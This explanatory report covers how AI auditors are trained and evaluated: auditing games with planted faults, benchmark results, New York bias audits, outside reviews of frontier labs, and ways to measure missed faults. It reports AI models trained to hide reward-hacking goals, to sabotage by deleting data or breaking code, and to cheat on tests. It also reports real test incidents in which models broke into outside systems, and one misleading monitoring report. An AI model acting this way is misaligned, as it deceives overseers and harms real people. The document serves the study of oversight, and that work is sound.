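Trainers can't realistically copy the true rate of serious failures, because at a rate of 2% a trainee would see one failure in every 50 cases on average. If half the cases were faulty, trainees would see enough faults to learn from. Trainers could then give them a longer run of mostly sound cases, without saying how many faults to expect, to test whether they keep looking.

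## Practice on AI models with planted faults

Auditors can learn to notice a missing date from invented documents, but they need a model to practice on to learn how to examine one. AI researchers therefore plant a fault in a model for them to find. One team, the builders, trains a model to misbehave in a particular way. Another team, the auditors, investigates it without knowing what the builders did, and then the builders reveal the answer. Researchers call this exercise an *auditing game* and the altered model a *model organism*, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people.

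Real audits rarely come with an answer key. In an auditing game, auditors who report nothing soon learn whether there was something to find.

### How builders plant a fault

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released *AuditBench*, a collection of 56 altered models with 14 planted faults among them, for testing auditors' methods. One fault is favouritism, in which the model gives Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise and treats everyone else normally. To plant each fault, the team trained some models on 3,000 sample conversations that display it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which the model had supposedly displayed it.

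Many of the altered models then revealed the fault too easily. Sheshadri and colleagues report that those trained on documents did so in response to about 51% of test prompts. Further training not to reveal the fault reduced this to about 2% with the more effective of two methods. The auditors can chat with the finished model and, if the builders allow it, search its training data or examine its internal workings.

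### The Anthropic exercise of March 2025

The best-known auditing game comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks and colleagues at Anthropic. Its planted fault concerns chatbot training, in which a separate program called a reward model scores the chatbot's answers and the chatbot learns to give answers that score well. If the reward model gives high scores for odd reasons, the chatbot may learn to give answers that score well instead of answers that serve the user.

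*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model deliberately trained to exploit the biases of reward models and hide that it was doing so. The builders first trained it on documents covering 52 supposed biases. The model might recommend a film at the end of an answer about photosynthesis, or write that July has 31.0 days. Auditors who listed these habits still had to work out that one goal explained them all.

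Three of the four human teams found the hidden goal. They could use several techniques, including a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that inspecting those concepts helped teams identify the goal.

Marks and colleagues also found that when the model wrote the user's side of a conversation instead of its own, it revealed something about the biases in 1.2% of samples. An auditor who tried this ten times would have about an 11% chance of seeing a clue, and 200 tries would raise that to 91%. Auditors can learn from this that they may need to try a technique many times before they can reasonably give up on it.

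Four teams are too few to show how good auditors are at finding planted faults. Three successes in four attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%. The same people cannot repeat the exercise, because they already know the answer.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues later rebuilt the altered model from a freely available one so anyone could study it. In their version, the trick of having the model write the user's side of the conversation stopped working after the final round of secrecy training. They did not run a new game with human auditors.

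### AI agents as auditors

An AI agent can repeat the same exercise without remembering the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes three such agents. One investigated the model from the March 2025 exercise and found the model's hidden goal in 13% of attempts. The agent often fixated on its first idea. When Anthropic ran many copies and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

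Another agent wrote tests for a specified behaviour, and in 88% of runs its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from those without it. The third agent held hundreds of conversations with altered models and uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours, although a person had to review the many suspicious conversations it produced. Anthropic had used the March 2025 game while developing the investigating agent, so that agent's score on the game may overstate its ability.

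Sheshadri and colleagues used a simpler agent on the AuditBench models, with 16 attempts per model for each set of tools. These are some of its overall success rates:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper that writes many openings for the model to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| A helper that makes the model write many users' messages | 53.2% |
| Summaries of conversations from another auditing agent | 30.9% |
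| An internal adjustment meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The scoring was generous because the agent could make ten predictions about each model and succeeded if any of them was right. A human auditor who reported nine false findings with every true one would soon lose clients. All 56 models also had a planted fault, so the test did not measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm about a sound model.

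The agent's mistakes could be useful teaching material. The adjusted models often confessed to misconduct they had not been trained to commit, which sent the agent after false leads. In another case, a tool pointed to concepts from programming competitions, which was a good clue because the model's fault was to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passed the tests. The agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the fault. A trainee could study that record and say what they would have asked next.

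However, these mistakes may not be typical of people. Anthropic notes that its agents sometimes struggle where a human wouldn't, such as when keeping track of a long investigation. Sheshadri and colleagues also point out that concealed ability has been hard to detect in some exercises.

#### A game with sound models

In some games, auditors must tell altered models from sound ones. In Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues' *Who's the Evil Twin?* (2025), the builders train two models that perform almost identically on harmless data, and the auditors try to identify the one with a hidden harmful behaviour.

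In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, and included two versions without such training. They used Petri, Anthropic's free auditing agent, to produce about 2,100 test conversations. A researcher who does similar work in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to identify the saboteurs.

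The researcher classified all five models correctly, which coin tosses would do only once in 32 attempts on average. Petri's summary report and average scores exposed just one of the three saboteurs. Petri had flagged sabotage by the other two in individual conversations, but these were hard to spot among thousands of others. The researcher found them by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores.

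The sound models sometimes misbehaved too. One gave a misleading report when asked to monitor another AI, so the researcher had to decide whether this was sabotage or an isolated lapse. Making that judgment is good practice for real audits, where a sound model will also make mistakes. The saboteurs were fairly easy to catch, though, because Treutlein and colleagues had not trained them to evade detection.

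Trainees will probably need to know how to check an auditing agent's work as well as how to question a model themselves. Anthropic already uses such agents on its own models, and Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute has used Petri in its research.

### Whether planted faults resemble real ones

Builders usually plant a fault through a short period of training on one subject. Faults in commercial models can arise by accident during much longer and more varied training. Planted faults might therefore be easier to find, and auditors might learn tricks that work only on them.

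One such trick is to ask a model whether it has any surprising beliefs. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) taught models false facts and found that this question often exposed them. It worked because the training documents had described the facts as surprising. Real faults don't come from such documents, so the trick would be of little use in an audit. Slocum and colleagues advise builders to check for these shortcuts.

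A planted fault can also leave traces inside the model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared 33 altered models with the originals while both processed unrelated web text. The differences in internal activity often revealed what the builders had trained the altered model on. An AI agent that saw these differences was more than 30 times better at identifying specific details of that training than one that could only chat with the models. Auditors of commercial models, however, often have no unaltered original for comparison.

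Minder and colleagues mostly removed these traces by mixing unrelated material into the training, but this doesn't work reliably. Szablewski and colleagues built 61 models with harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food or a habit of mentioning submarines when discussing military matters. In eight comparisons using one auditing tool, mixing in unrelated material made the quirk harder to find twice, made it easier to find twice, and had little effect four times.

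Quirks of the same type were similarly strong across the 61 models, yet some models were far easier to audit than others. Blending the quirk into a model's ordinary training often made it harder to find. Training a fresh model on an altered model's answers hid the quirk even better, and the tool's average success rate fell from 41.1% to 16.3%. A trainee's score may therefore depend as much on how the builders made the model as on the trainee's skill.

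#### Biased medical models

The medical biases in Wang, Bau and Wallace's *How to train your model organism* (2026) are probably the planted faults closest to those in an ordinary system audit. The paper describes models trained to favour a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, aggressive treatment for young patients or low doses for Asian patients. An AI agent then audited 163 of these models. It found the racial bias most easily and the age bias least easily. It did better on models whose written reasoning mentioned the bias, which a real model might never do. The agent also started with ten examples of biased answers, a hint that few auditors get.

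Wang and colleagues warn that training a model only to display a fault can damage its other abilities. For example, one altered model from an earlier collection kept repeating itself in ordinary conversation. They recommend checking that an altered model still knows as much, converses as well and reasons as naturally as the original. Builders can repair some of the damage by partly reversing the changes from training.

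More realistic models were not always harder to audit, so trainers can't assume that using one will make an exercise harder. Models with the racial bias revealed more about it when they had kept more of their medical knowledge, while models with the gender bias revealed less when they had kept more of their conversational ability.

#### Tools on naturally occurring faults

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct evidence on the realism objection, because the researchers studied odd behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, Google's Gemma model claimed in 26 of 30 attempts that a piece of code produced numbers from 2 to 9, when the true range was 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed two values in the code from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake only once in 30 attempts, which showed that the original names had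 misled it.

Karvonen and colleagues then asked another AI to predict which changes to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour. They gave it three kinds of tool for reading the model's internal activity, but none improved its predictions, even though all three had helped auditors find planted faults.

This is probably because a planted fault often shows up as something out of place. If a model is hiding a secret word, a tool may detect it even though nobody has mentioned it. In the Gemma case, the cause was already in the prompt, so an auditor who saw "max" and "min" in the tool's output would have no reason to find them strange. The tools also rarely reported that one thing caused another.

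This result should make auditors cautious about tools that have succeeded only on planted faults. The comparison isn't exact, because predicting the effect of a change is a different task from searching for an unknown fault. The experiment also tested tools used by AI agents, so it did not show whether human skills carry over. Nobody seems to have tested whether people who practise on planted faults get better at finding natural ones.

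The same method could supply more realistic exercises. Each investigation costs about $1 to $2 and produces a list of changes that altered the behaviour, along with plausible ones that didn't. A trainee could suggest causes for a real model's mistake, design a test for each, and compare the results with the list.

#### How researchers answer the objection

Researchers who build these games largely accept the objection. Anthropic acknowledges that artificial behaviours may not represent those in real models, but notes that planting them lets researchers measure what an auditor missed. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing auditing tools on models built in many different ways, because nobody knows which will most resemble future models. Szablewski and colleagues recommend the same, and also want builders to make sure the models they compare display a fault equally often.

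Practicing on varied models is a good way to keep auditors from relying on tricks, since a shortcut that works on one model may fail on the next. But auditors usually still know that there is a fault to find. To prepare them for the prevalence effect, trainers should also include models without planted faults, as Treutlein and colleagues did.

### What the games leave out

An auditing game usually ends when the auditors name the fault. In a real audit, they would still have to show which requirement the model failed to meet, judge how serious the failure was and defend the finding to the auditee. A fault such as flattering users may be annoying without breaking any law or company promise.

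The auditors in these games also have nobody to interview. They don't have to find out that a manager overruled a bad test result, or ask why the records for one week are missing. The builders have no product launch to protect and no reason to argue that the fault is outside the audit's scope.

Real investigations of models involve much of this other work. METR, for example, sent two staff members and a contractor to OpenAI for a total of six days to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and they had to reconstruct what the company's agents had done. An auditor who had practised only on altered models would be poorly prepared for that.

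A trainer could add some of these difficulties by inventing a company around the altered model. The company might have promised to test every model for political bias before release. The trainee would examine a model with a planted bias, find a test record that looks reassuring, and interview a manager who wants to launch the next day. The trainee would then have to decide whether the test was too weak or the company had ignored its result. This would take longer to prepare than an ordinary auditing game, but trainees would practice skills that frontier auditors need to use together.

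### Courses that use altered models

Some technical courses already teach parts of this work. *New ARENA material*, a 2026 announcement from a training programme for AI safety researchers, describes exercises that each take one or two days. In one set, learners study models that behave badly in general after training on narrow harmful material. In another, they build a small version of Petri. Learners also work out what went wrong in a failed experiment, which is useful practice in doubting their own tools. The announcement doesn't describe a blind game, and its author still hoped somebody would write exercises on training altered models.

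MAIA, a student AI safety group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, lists audits of models' hidden goals and behaviour among a course's learning goals and recommends the March 2025 paper as reading. Reading it teaches students how the auditing game works, but also gives away the answer. None of the professional certificates described earlier is a qualification in frontier auditing, the field where this kind of practice would be most valuable.

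A course could start with the AuditBench models, which are free to download and include smaller versions that need less computing power. But the list of the 14 faults planted in them is also public. A trainee who had read it would have a 71% chance of naming the right fault in ten guesses without opening the model, and a 7% chance in one guess. A trainer should therefore allow fewer guesses, require evidence for each, and preferably plant some faults that aren't on the list.

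## What AI audits have caught and missed

The main studies of published AI audits show what auditors reported, some of what they got wrong, and how often the fault lay with the law or the officials enforcing it. They don't record how the auditors trained, so they can't show whether a course or certificate helps auditors find real failures. Outside reviewers have found real problems at frontier companies.

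### Bias audits in New York

New York City's hiring-tool law requires employers to publish a summary of each bias audit, which lets outsiders check the auditors' work. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every summary posted between July 2023 and November 2024. They found 44 reports by 11 auditors, containing 116 audits that each covered one tool and one kind of job.

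In 53% of these 116 audits, at least one impact ratio fell below 0.8, the usual warning level for bias. All of the low ratios came from comparing applicants by race, or by race and sex together, so auditors who compared only men with women would have found none.

A low ratio does not prove discrimination, and in a small group it can arise by chance. In a group of ten applicants, one decision changes the selection rate by ten percentage points. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a low one and keep using the tool.

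#### Mistakes by auditors

Some reports contained errors that a colleague with no special knowledge could have caught before publication. In these reports, a group's selection rate did not equal the number of people selected divided by the number who applied, although both numbers were in the same table.

Test data caused worse problems. About 16% of the reports relied on it, which the law allows when there are too few real applicants for a statistically significant audit. Some of the applicants' scores came from a random-number function in the programming language Python. Random scores favour no group, so with enough invented applicants, about half of every group will score above the median and every ratio will be close to 1, however biased the hiring tool is. In another case, the test data gave every group the same selection rate.

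Auditors also calculated the impact ratio differently. The law defines it as a group's rate divided by the highest group's rate, so it should never exceed 1. Yet 54% of the audits had at least one ratio above 1, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. Suppose a tool selects half of a large group A and two of the three applicants in group C. An auditor who thinks C is too small to be the comparison group will divide 67% by 50% and report a ratio of 1.33 for C. An auditor who uses C as the comparison will report 0.75 for A, which looks like a sign of bias against A.

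One auditor declared that tools had "passed" its standards even when it didn't know the race or sex of the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool. It may have failed some in unpublished audits, since an employer that received a bad result could have dropped the tool and published nothing.

This collection of audits is not quite enough to test the effect of training. BABL AI, which trains some of its own staff through its certificate programme, produced 16% of the reports, or about seven. Gerchick and colleagues have released their data, so another researcher could compare the errors in BABL AI's reports with those in the rest. But seven reports are few, the firms audited different tools, and firms don't have to disclose in their reports whether the auditors held a certificate.

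#### Missing race and sex data

In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants. In several audits, this information was missing for well over half of the applicants.

As with the invented hiring tool earlier, such gaps can move an impact ratio across the warning level. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far each ratio could move. Suppose a group has *n* known applicants, the tool selected *s* of them, and another *x* applicants have no recorded group. If all *x* belonged to this group, its selection rate would be between these limits:

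*s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*)

If a tool selects 100 of 200 men and 90 of 200 women, for example, the impact ratio is a reassuring 0.90. But if there were 50 more applicants whose sex nobody recorded, and all of them were women, the true ratio would be 0.72 if the tool rejected them all (90/250 divided by 50%) or 1.12 if it selected them all (140/250 divided by 50%).

When Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the real audits, they found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They concede that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%, which is still high. The law requires auditors only to state how many applicants they left out, but a good auditor could work out the range in a few minutes and report it.

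#### Employers, the law and the city

Better auditors can't help if an employer never hires one. In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers. Only 18 employers had posted an audit report, and 13 had posted the notice telling applicants about the tool. According to Gerchick and colleagues, the reports contained 386 impact ratios, 96% of them above 0.8. This high share may partly reflect which employers chose to publish.

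The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, because it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human decisions. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that the city limits this to three situations: the tool's output is the only factor in a decision, is the most important factor, or overrides other conclusions. An employer can say that its recruiters also read each CV and give it more weight than the score. NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024) quotes Jacob Metcalf, one of Wright's co-authors, as saying this gave employers "almost unlimited discretion". Ben Fichter, whose firm had audited tools for a few dozen vendors, said many employers did argue that their tools fell outside the law. Wright and colleagues therefore use "null compliance" for cases in which an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the law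 required one.

The law also lets an auditor combine data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer can rely on an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants, even if it sets a different pass mark from the other employers. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted audits of tools made by the vendor HireVue that seemed to include results from the same underlying analyses. Readers couldn't find out how JetBlue's own applicants had fared, though the auditor, DCI Consulting, may have followed the rules.

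Enforcement was weak too. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined how the city enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. According to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*, the city had reviewed 32 companies and flagged one compliance issue, while the Comptroller's team found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. The city had particular trouble with employers that did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, the ones it most needed to catch.

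The Comptroller's December 2025 report called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the accuracy of the city's reviews and its handling of complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city agreed to adopt most of the recommendations.

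Better training for auditors would fix only some of these problems:

| Problem | Main cause | Would training auditors help? |
|---|---|---|
| Rates that don't match the counts beside them | Auditor | Yes |
| Random numbers used as applicants' scores | Auditor | Yes, if the auditor can afford to refuse the job |
| Unknown race or sex | Employers' records | Partly, since an auditor can report a range |
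| Audits with little of the employer's own data | Law | Only if the auditor explains the limitation |
| No published audit | Employers and the law | No |
| Possible violations that the city overlooked | City | No |

Gerchick and colleagues attribute few of the problems they found to people breaking the law's rules. An auditor could follow every rule and still produce an incomplete or misleading audit.

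### Audits under Europe's Digital Services Act

The European Union's platform audits cover much harder questions than New York's. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess "systemic risks", including risks to fundamental rights and democratic processes. An auditor cannot use a simple ratio to judge whether a platform has done this diligently.

Terzis and colleagues note that the act does not specify how to assess a complicated algorithm that keeps changing. Suppose two auditors check whether a platform has properly assessed its effect on elections. One reads the platform's assessment and interviews the staff who wrote it. The other also sets up test accounts and records which political videos the platform recommends. Both might conclude that the platform complied, although only the second auditor checked what the algorithm recommends.

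The paper warns that traditional audit firms could standardise the work until the more ambitious methods developed by researchers disappear, and that subcontracting and tight deadlines could have the same effect. It came out before the platforms published their first audits, so these were predictions based on the law and the audit industry's stated plans. They are plausible, but they can't show how thorough the actual audits were.

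It is also hard to tell from the published reports whether auditors agree with one another. If one auditor approves a video platform's risk assessment and another criticises a shopping site's, the platforms may have done work of different quality. To measure agreement, two auditors would have to examine the same platform over the same period. The act allows something similar, since approved academic researchers can request a platform's data to study systemic risks, and their results could reveal a problem that the paid auditor missed.

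### Outside reviews of frontier companies

Outsiders have found serious problems in frontier models. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on a hacking exercise in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model's usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that in nine of 43 runs, the model acted outside the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

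AISI's testers caught this behaviour partly because they ran the exercise many times. If the true rate was nine in 43, a single run would have had a 79% chance of missing it, five runs a 31% chance, and ten runs about a 10% chance. The test also exposed outsiders to the model's actions, and AISI no longer enables internet access as standard.

Preparing for an outside review can also expose a problem. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. The search had missed some transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Anthropic staff noticed this in August while gathering files for METR, and that the missing transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. Without the outside review, Anthropic might not have found that incident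 that month.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

#### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's reviews mostly find weaknesses in a company's reasoning. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. The finding is useful, but it doesn't show that the claim was false.

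Anthropic's next risk report, in August, covered misalignment, the danger that a model might pursue harmful goals of its own. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

In their October review, Jurkovic and colleagues tentatively agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, a reason that will weaken as models improve. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was fairly light, since it relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and METR was not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk.

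This doubt matters because of how the argument works. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* describes how Anthropic treats the fact that it has not seen serious misalignment as evidence that the risk is low. How reassuring that is depends on how likely the company would be to notice. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there was a 10% chance of serious misalignment before anyone looked, and that the monitoring never raises a false alarm:

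| Chance that monitoring would reveal serious misalignment | Chance of misalignment after monitoring finds none |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 9.1% |

If the monitoring is good, finding nothing cuts the risk by almost nine-tenths. If it is poor, finding nothing hardly changes the estimate.

METR read a version of the report that included examples Anthropic had left out of the public one. These examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A student who practised on the public report could reason well and still overestimate the monitoring.

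### A factory certified weeks before a fire

The Pakistani factory fire mentioned earlier killed more than 250 people at the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi on 11 September 2012. About three weeks before the fire, the Italian certification body RINA had certified the factory against SA8000, a labour standard that covers health and safety as well as child labour and working hours. A local partner had carried out the audit on RINA's behalf.

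An early judicial inquiry attributed the fire to a short circuit and blamed the factory's owners and the government departments that should have enforced safety rules. Later investigators concluded that it was arson linked to extortion, and in 2020 a Pakistani court sentenced two men to death. Either way, locked exits trapped workers inside. RINA has denied responsibility.

An audit could fail to report a locked exit for several reasons. The exit may have been unlocked on the day of the inspection. The inspectors may never have tried the door, which better training could fix. Or they may have found it locked and left that out of the report, perhaps to please the client, in which case they needed more independence.

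AI auditors face the same difficulty when a safeguard works in one place but not another. The Next Web reports that Anthropic introduced filters against biological-weapons requests in May 2025 but did not run them on contractors' chats until April 2026. An auditor who tested the public version of a model during those 11 months would have seen the filters working. To find the gap, the auditor would have had to ask for a list of every way people could reach the model and test each one.

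### How to measure what auditors miss

#### Planted faults

An audit firm can plant faults in a practice audit and count how many an auditor finds. If an auditor finds 18 out of 20, the success rate is 90%, but with so few faults, luck could have played a large part. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 68% to 99%. An auditor with a true rate of 68% would find 18 or more only about once in 40 such tests, and one with a true rate of 99% would find 18 or fewer about as rarely.

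The test therefore can't distinguish an excellent auditor from one who misses almost a third of faults. Finding 180 out of 200 would narrow the interval to between 85% and 94%. Few people have time to examine 200 faults, but a firm could combine the results of many auditors to measure how well its training works overall.

Anthropic's larger search found all four known incidents again, which is a good sign, but by the same calculation the 95% interval for its detection rate is 40% to 100%. The people who designed the search also knew about those four incidents, which may have made the incidents easier to find.

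Testing whether certified auditors find more faults than uncertified ones would not require a very large study. Suppose certified auditors find 90% of serious faults and uncertified ones find 70%. If each auditor examined one file containing one serious fault, a study with about 62 auditors in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The study should also include files without faults.

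Even a well-run study would leave out some of the difficulty of real audits, because participants don't risk losing a client when they report a fault. The study would show whether auditors can find faults, but not whether they would report them.

#### Two teams auditing one system

The number of faults in a real system is unknown, but two teams can estimate it by auditing the system independently, a method biologists also use to count fish.

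Suppose team A finds 12 faults, team B finds 10, and six are on both lists. Team A found six of team B's 10, which suggests that it finds about 60% of all faults. If its 12 faults are 60% of the total, the system has about 20. Together the teams found 16 different faults, so they probably missed about four.

The estimate assumes that the teams' chances of finding a fault are independent, which may be wrong if they took the same course. Suppose a system has 20 faults, eight of them of a kind the course didn't cover. Team A finds ten of the other 12, team B finds nine, and eight are on both lists. The formula gives a total of about 11, which is also the number of different faults they found. The teams would conclude that they had found almost every fault, although they had missed nine of the 20.

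Teams also need to agree on what counts as one fault, because one team might report "poor oversight" while the other lists three late reviews and an untrained manager. Someone outside both teams should match up the findings on the two lists.

The New York Comptroller's review found 17 possible violations where the city had found one issue, which shows how much a second review can reveal. But some of the 17 may not be actual violations, and nobody can estimate the total without knowing whether the city's issue was among them.

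#### Tracing incidents back to earlier audits

When an AI system fails, investigators can go back to earlier audits and ask why nobody warned of the fault. They should first establish whether the fault existed at the time of the audit, whether it was within the audit's scope, and whether the auditors could see the evidence. The auditors missed the fault only if all three are true. Investigators should then find out what the auditors did with the evidence and, if they did see the fault, whether they misjudged it or someone removed it from the report.

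The fourth incident that Anthropic found involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. METR later reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risk of sabotage by that model. Blaming the reviewers for missing the incident would be unfair, because their review was about sabotage and Anthropic could hardly have pointed them to transcripts it had not yet noticed itself. The incident is still a good reason for future reviewers to ask how a company knows that its records are complete.

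Incidents alone can't give a detection rate, because they reveal only the faults that auditors missed. When an auditor finds a fault and the company fixes it, there is usually no incident to investigate. Investigators also need to know how many serious faults auditors caught. If a group of audits caught 30, and investigators later traced incidents to 10 more that the same auditors should have found, the detection rate was at most 30 out of 40, or 75%. The true rate could be much lower, since other missed faults may not have caused incidents yet.

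## Ways to share lessons from confidential audits

Other professions also prefer to keep their failures private, but some still teach from them. American inspectors of financial audits publish what the auditors got wrong but hide the client's name. An aviation scheme hides the name of the person who made the mistake. AI auditors could use both methods, although so few companies build frontier models that readers could often identify the company without its name.

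### How pilots report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an air traffic control clearance while approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia, descended too early, and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Investigators learned that another airline's crew had made the same mistake there six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), that airline had warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

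Like that airline, an AI audit firm that discovers a new kind of fault can tell its own staff but has no established way to tell auditors at other firms.

After the crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, agreed to fund the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots might not confess to an agency that can punish them, so NASA has run the system since it opened in April 1976. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens to a report:

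1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else describes an incident or hazard on a form. Their name and address go on a strip at the top.
2. Two analysts read the report within five working days. If it describes an urgent hazard, they alert whoever can fix it, without saying who reported it.
3. An analyst may telephone the reporter to clarify the details.
4. NASA removes all identifying information and returns the strip to the reporter as proof of the report.
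5. The most useful reports go into a public database, and NASA destroys the originals.

Reporters also get some legal protection. In *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the FAA promises not to use these reports to punish anyone. It can still record a violation it learns of some other way, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend their certificate if the violation was unintentional, the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days, and they had no other recorded violation in the previous five years. Reports of crimes and accidents aren't protected, and NASA passes them to the authorities with the reporter's name. The FAA states that NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality.

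By April 2026 NASA had received more than 2.3 million reports. Teachers can use its monthly newsletter of excerpts or its sets of 50 reports, each on one subject. NASA concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented. The database also can't show how common a mistake is, because people choose what to report.

The FAA's legal protection for pilots would be hard to copy for AI auditors. The FAA could promise not to use its own powers against pilots, but AI auditors mainly fear that a client will sue them for breach of contract, and a regulator can't simply waive a private contract. The client has to agree to the sharing, or a legislature has to permit it.

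AI auditors could avoid much of the confidentiality problem by reporting their own mistakes. A report such as "I accepted a summary table and never opened the log behind it" would teach a colleague something and reveal almost nothing about the client. A university or professional body could collect these reports, provided that whoever accredits the auditors promised not to use them as evidence of incompetence. The collection would still lack the mistakes that auditors never notice.

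### Inspection reports that hide the client

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the American regulator whose inspection results appeared earlier, names the audit firm in its inspection reports but not the company audited. PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures* explains that inspectors choose the audits, read the working papers and interview the audit team. They discuss any suspected deficiency with the firm and then put it in writing, and the firm can reply. The firm later receives the full draft report and has 30 days to challenge it.

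The published report calls the audited company "Issuer A" and gives its industry, unless the industry would identify it. An entry about the manufacturer in the earlier example might state that the firm did not test whether Issuer A had recorded its late-December sales in the right year. A trainee can learn from this which test was missing, but usually not whether the sales were recorded incorrectly, because inspectors see the auditor's file and the company's public statements but have no direct access to its managers or books.

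The law requires the PCAOB to publish its findings but lets it decide most of the format. PCAOB's *Seeing Through the Regulatory Looking Glass* reports that the board decided early on not to identify the audited companies.

Criticisms of a firm's quality control go into a separate part of the report, which is secret at first. They stay secret if the firm fixes the problems to the board's satisfaction within 12 months. Otherwise they become public, as parts of two older reports did in September 2026 (PCAOB, 2026). This gives firms a good reason to improve, but it also means that learners can't read about the firms that did, such as one that found out why its reviewers kept missing errors and fixed the problem.

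PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) groups examples of deficiencies by subject and lists the areas where they recur, so teachers don't have to search through individual reports. The inspection data are also free to download.

#### From enforcement cases to exercises

Inspectors can refer serious cases for enforcement, and the resulting public orders normally name the firm. A list of PCAOB announcements from December 2025 includes a penalty against an American firm that had failed, among other things, to properly supervise an unregistered firm in China. Asare and Wright based their fraud-checklist experiment on a similar case from the securities regulator.

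To turn such a case into an exercise, a teacher has to withhold the order until students have finished. The order explains what was wrong and which warning signs the auditors ignored, so a student who reads it first will find the failure obvious. The teacher should rebuild the file as it stood before anyone knew of the failure, including the harmless documents, and let students decide what to investigate. Even then, enforcement cases mostly show bad failures and give little practice with doubtful ones.

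AI auditing has no comparable body of cases. California could start one after 2029 if the state agency published its reasons whenever it removed an auditor from the registry.

#### The state of the American regulator

The PCAOB may provide less teaching material in the future. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed the proposal, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog. The PCAOB now has a mostly new board and less money. *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026) reports that it also planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate.

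The new board plans to inspect each firm's overall system of quality control instead of looking for deficiencies in particular audits, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. This may be a better way to improve firms, but criticisms of quality control are the ones the law keeps secret while firms fix them, so teachers could end up with fewer public examples. However, Ellis reports in Canadian Accountant that a new advisory council will consider how to make inspection reports more useful to readers.

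### Why removing the name may not be enough

A company called "Issuer A" is hard to identify because a large accounting firm audits many listed companies. Pilots who report to NASA are even harder to identify. NASA received 4,695 reports from airline and air-taxi pilots in February 2026 alone, so an account of a missed altitude could have come from any of thousands of people.

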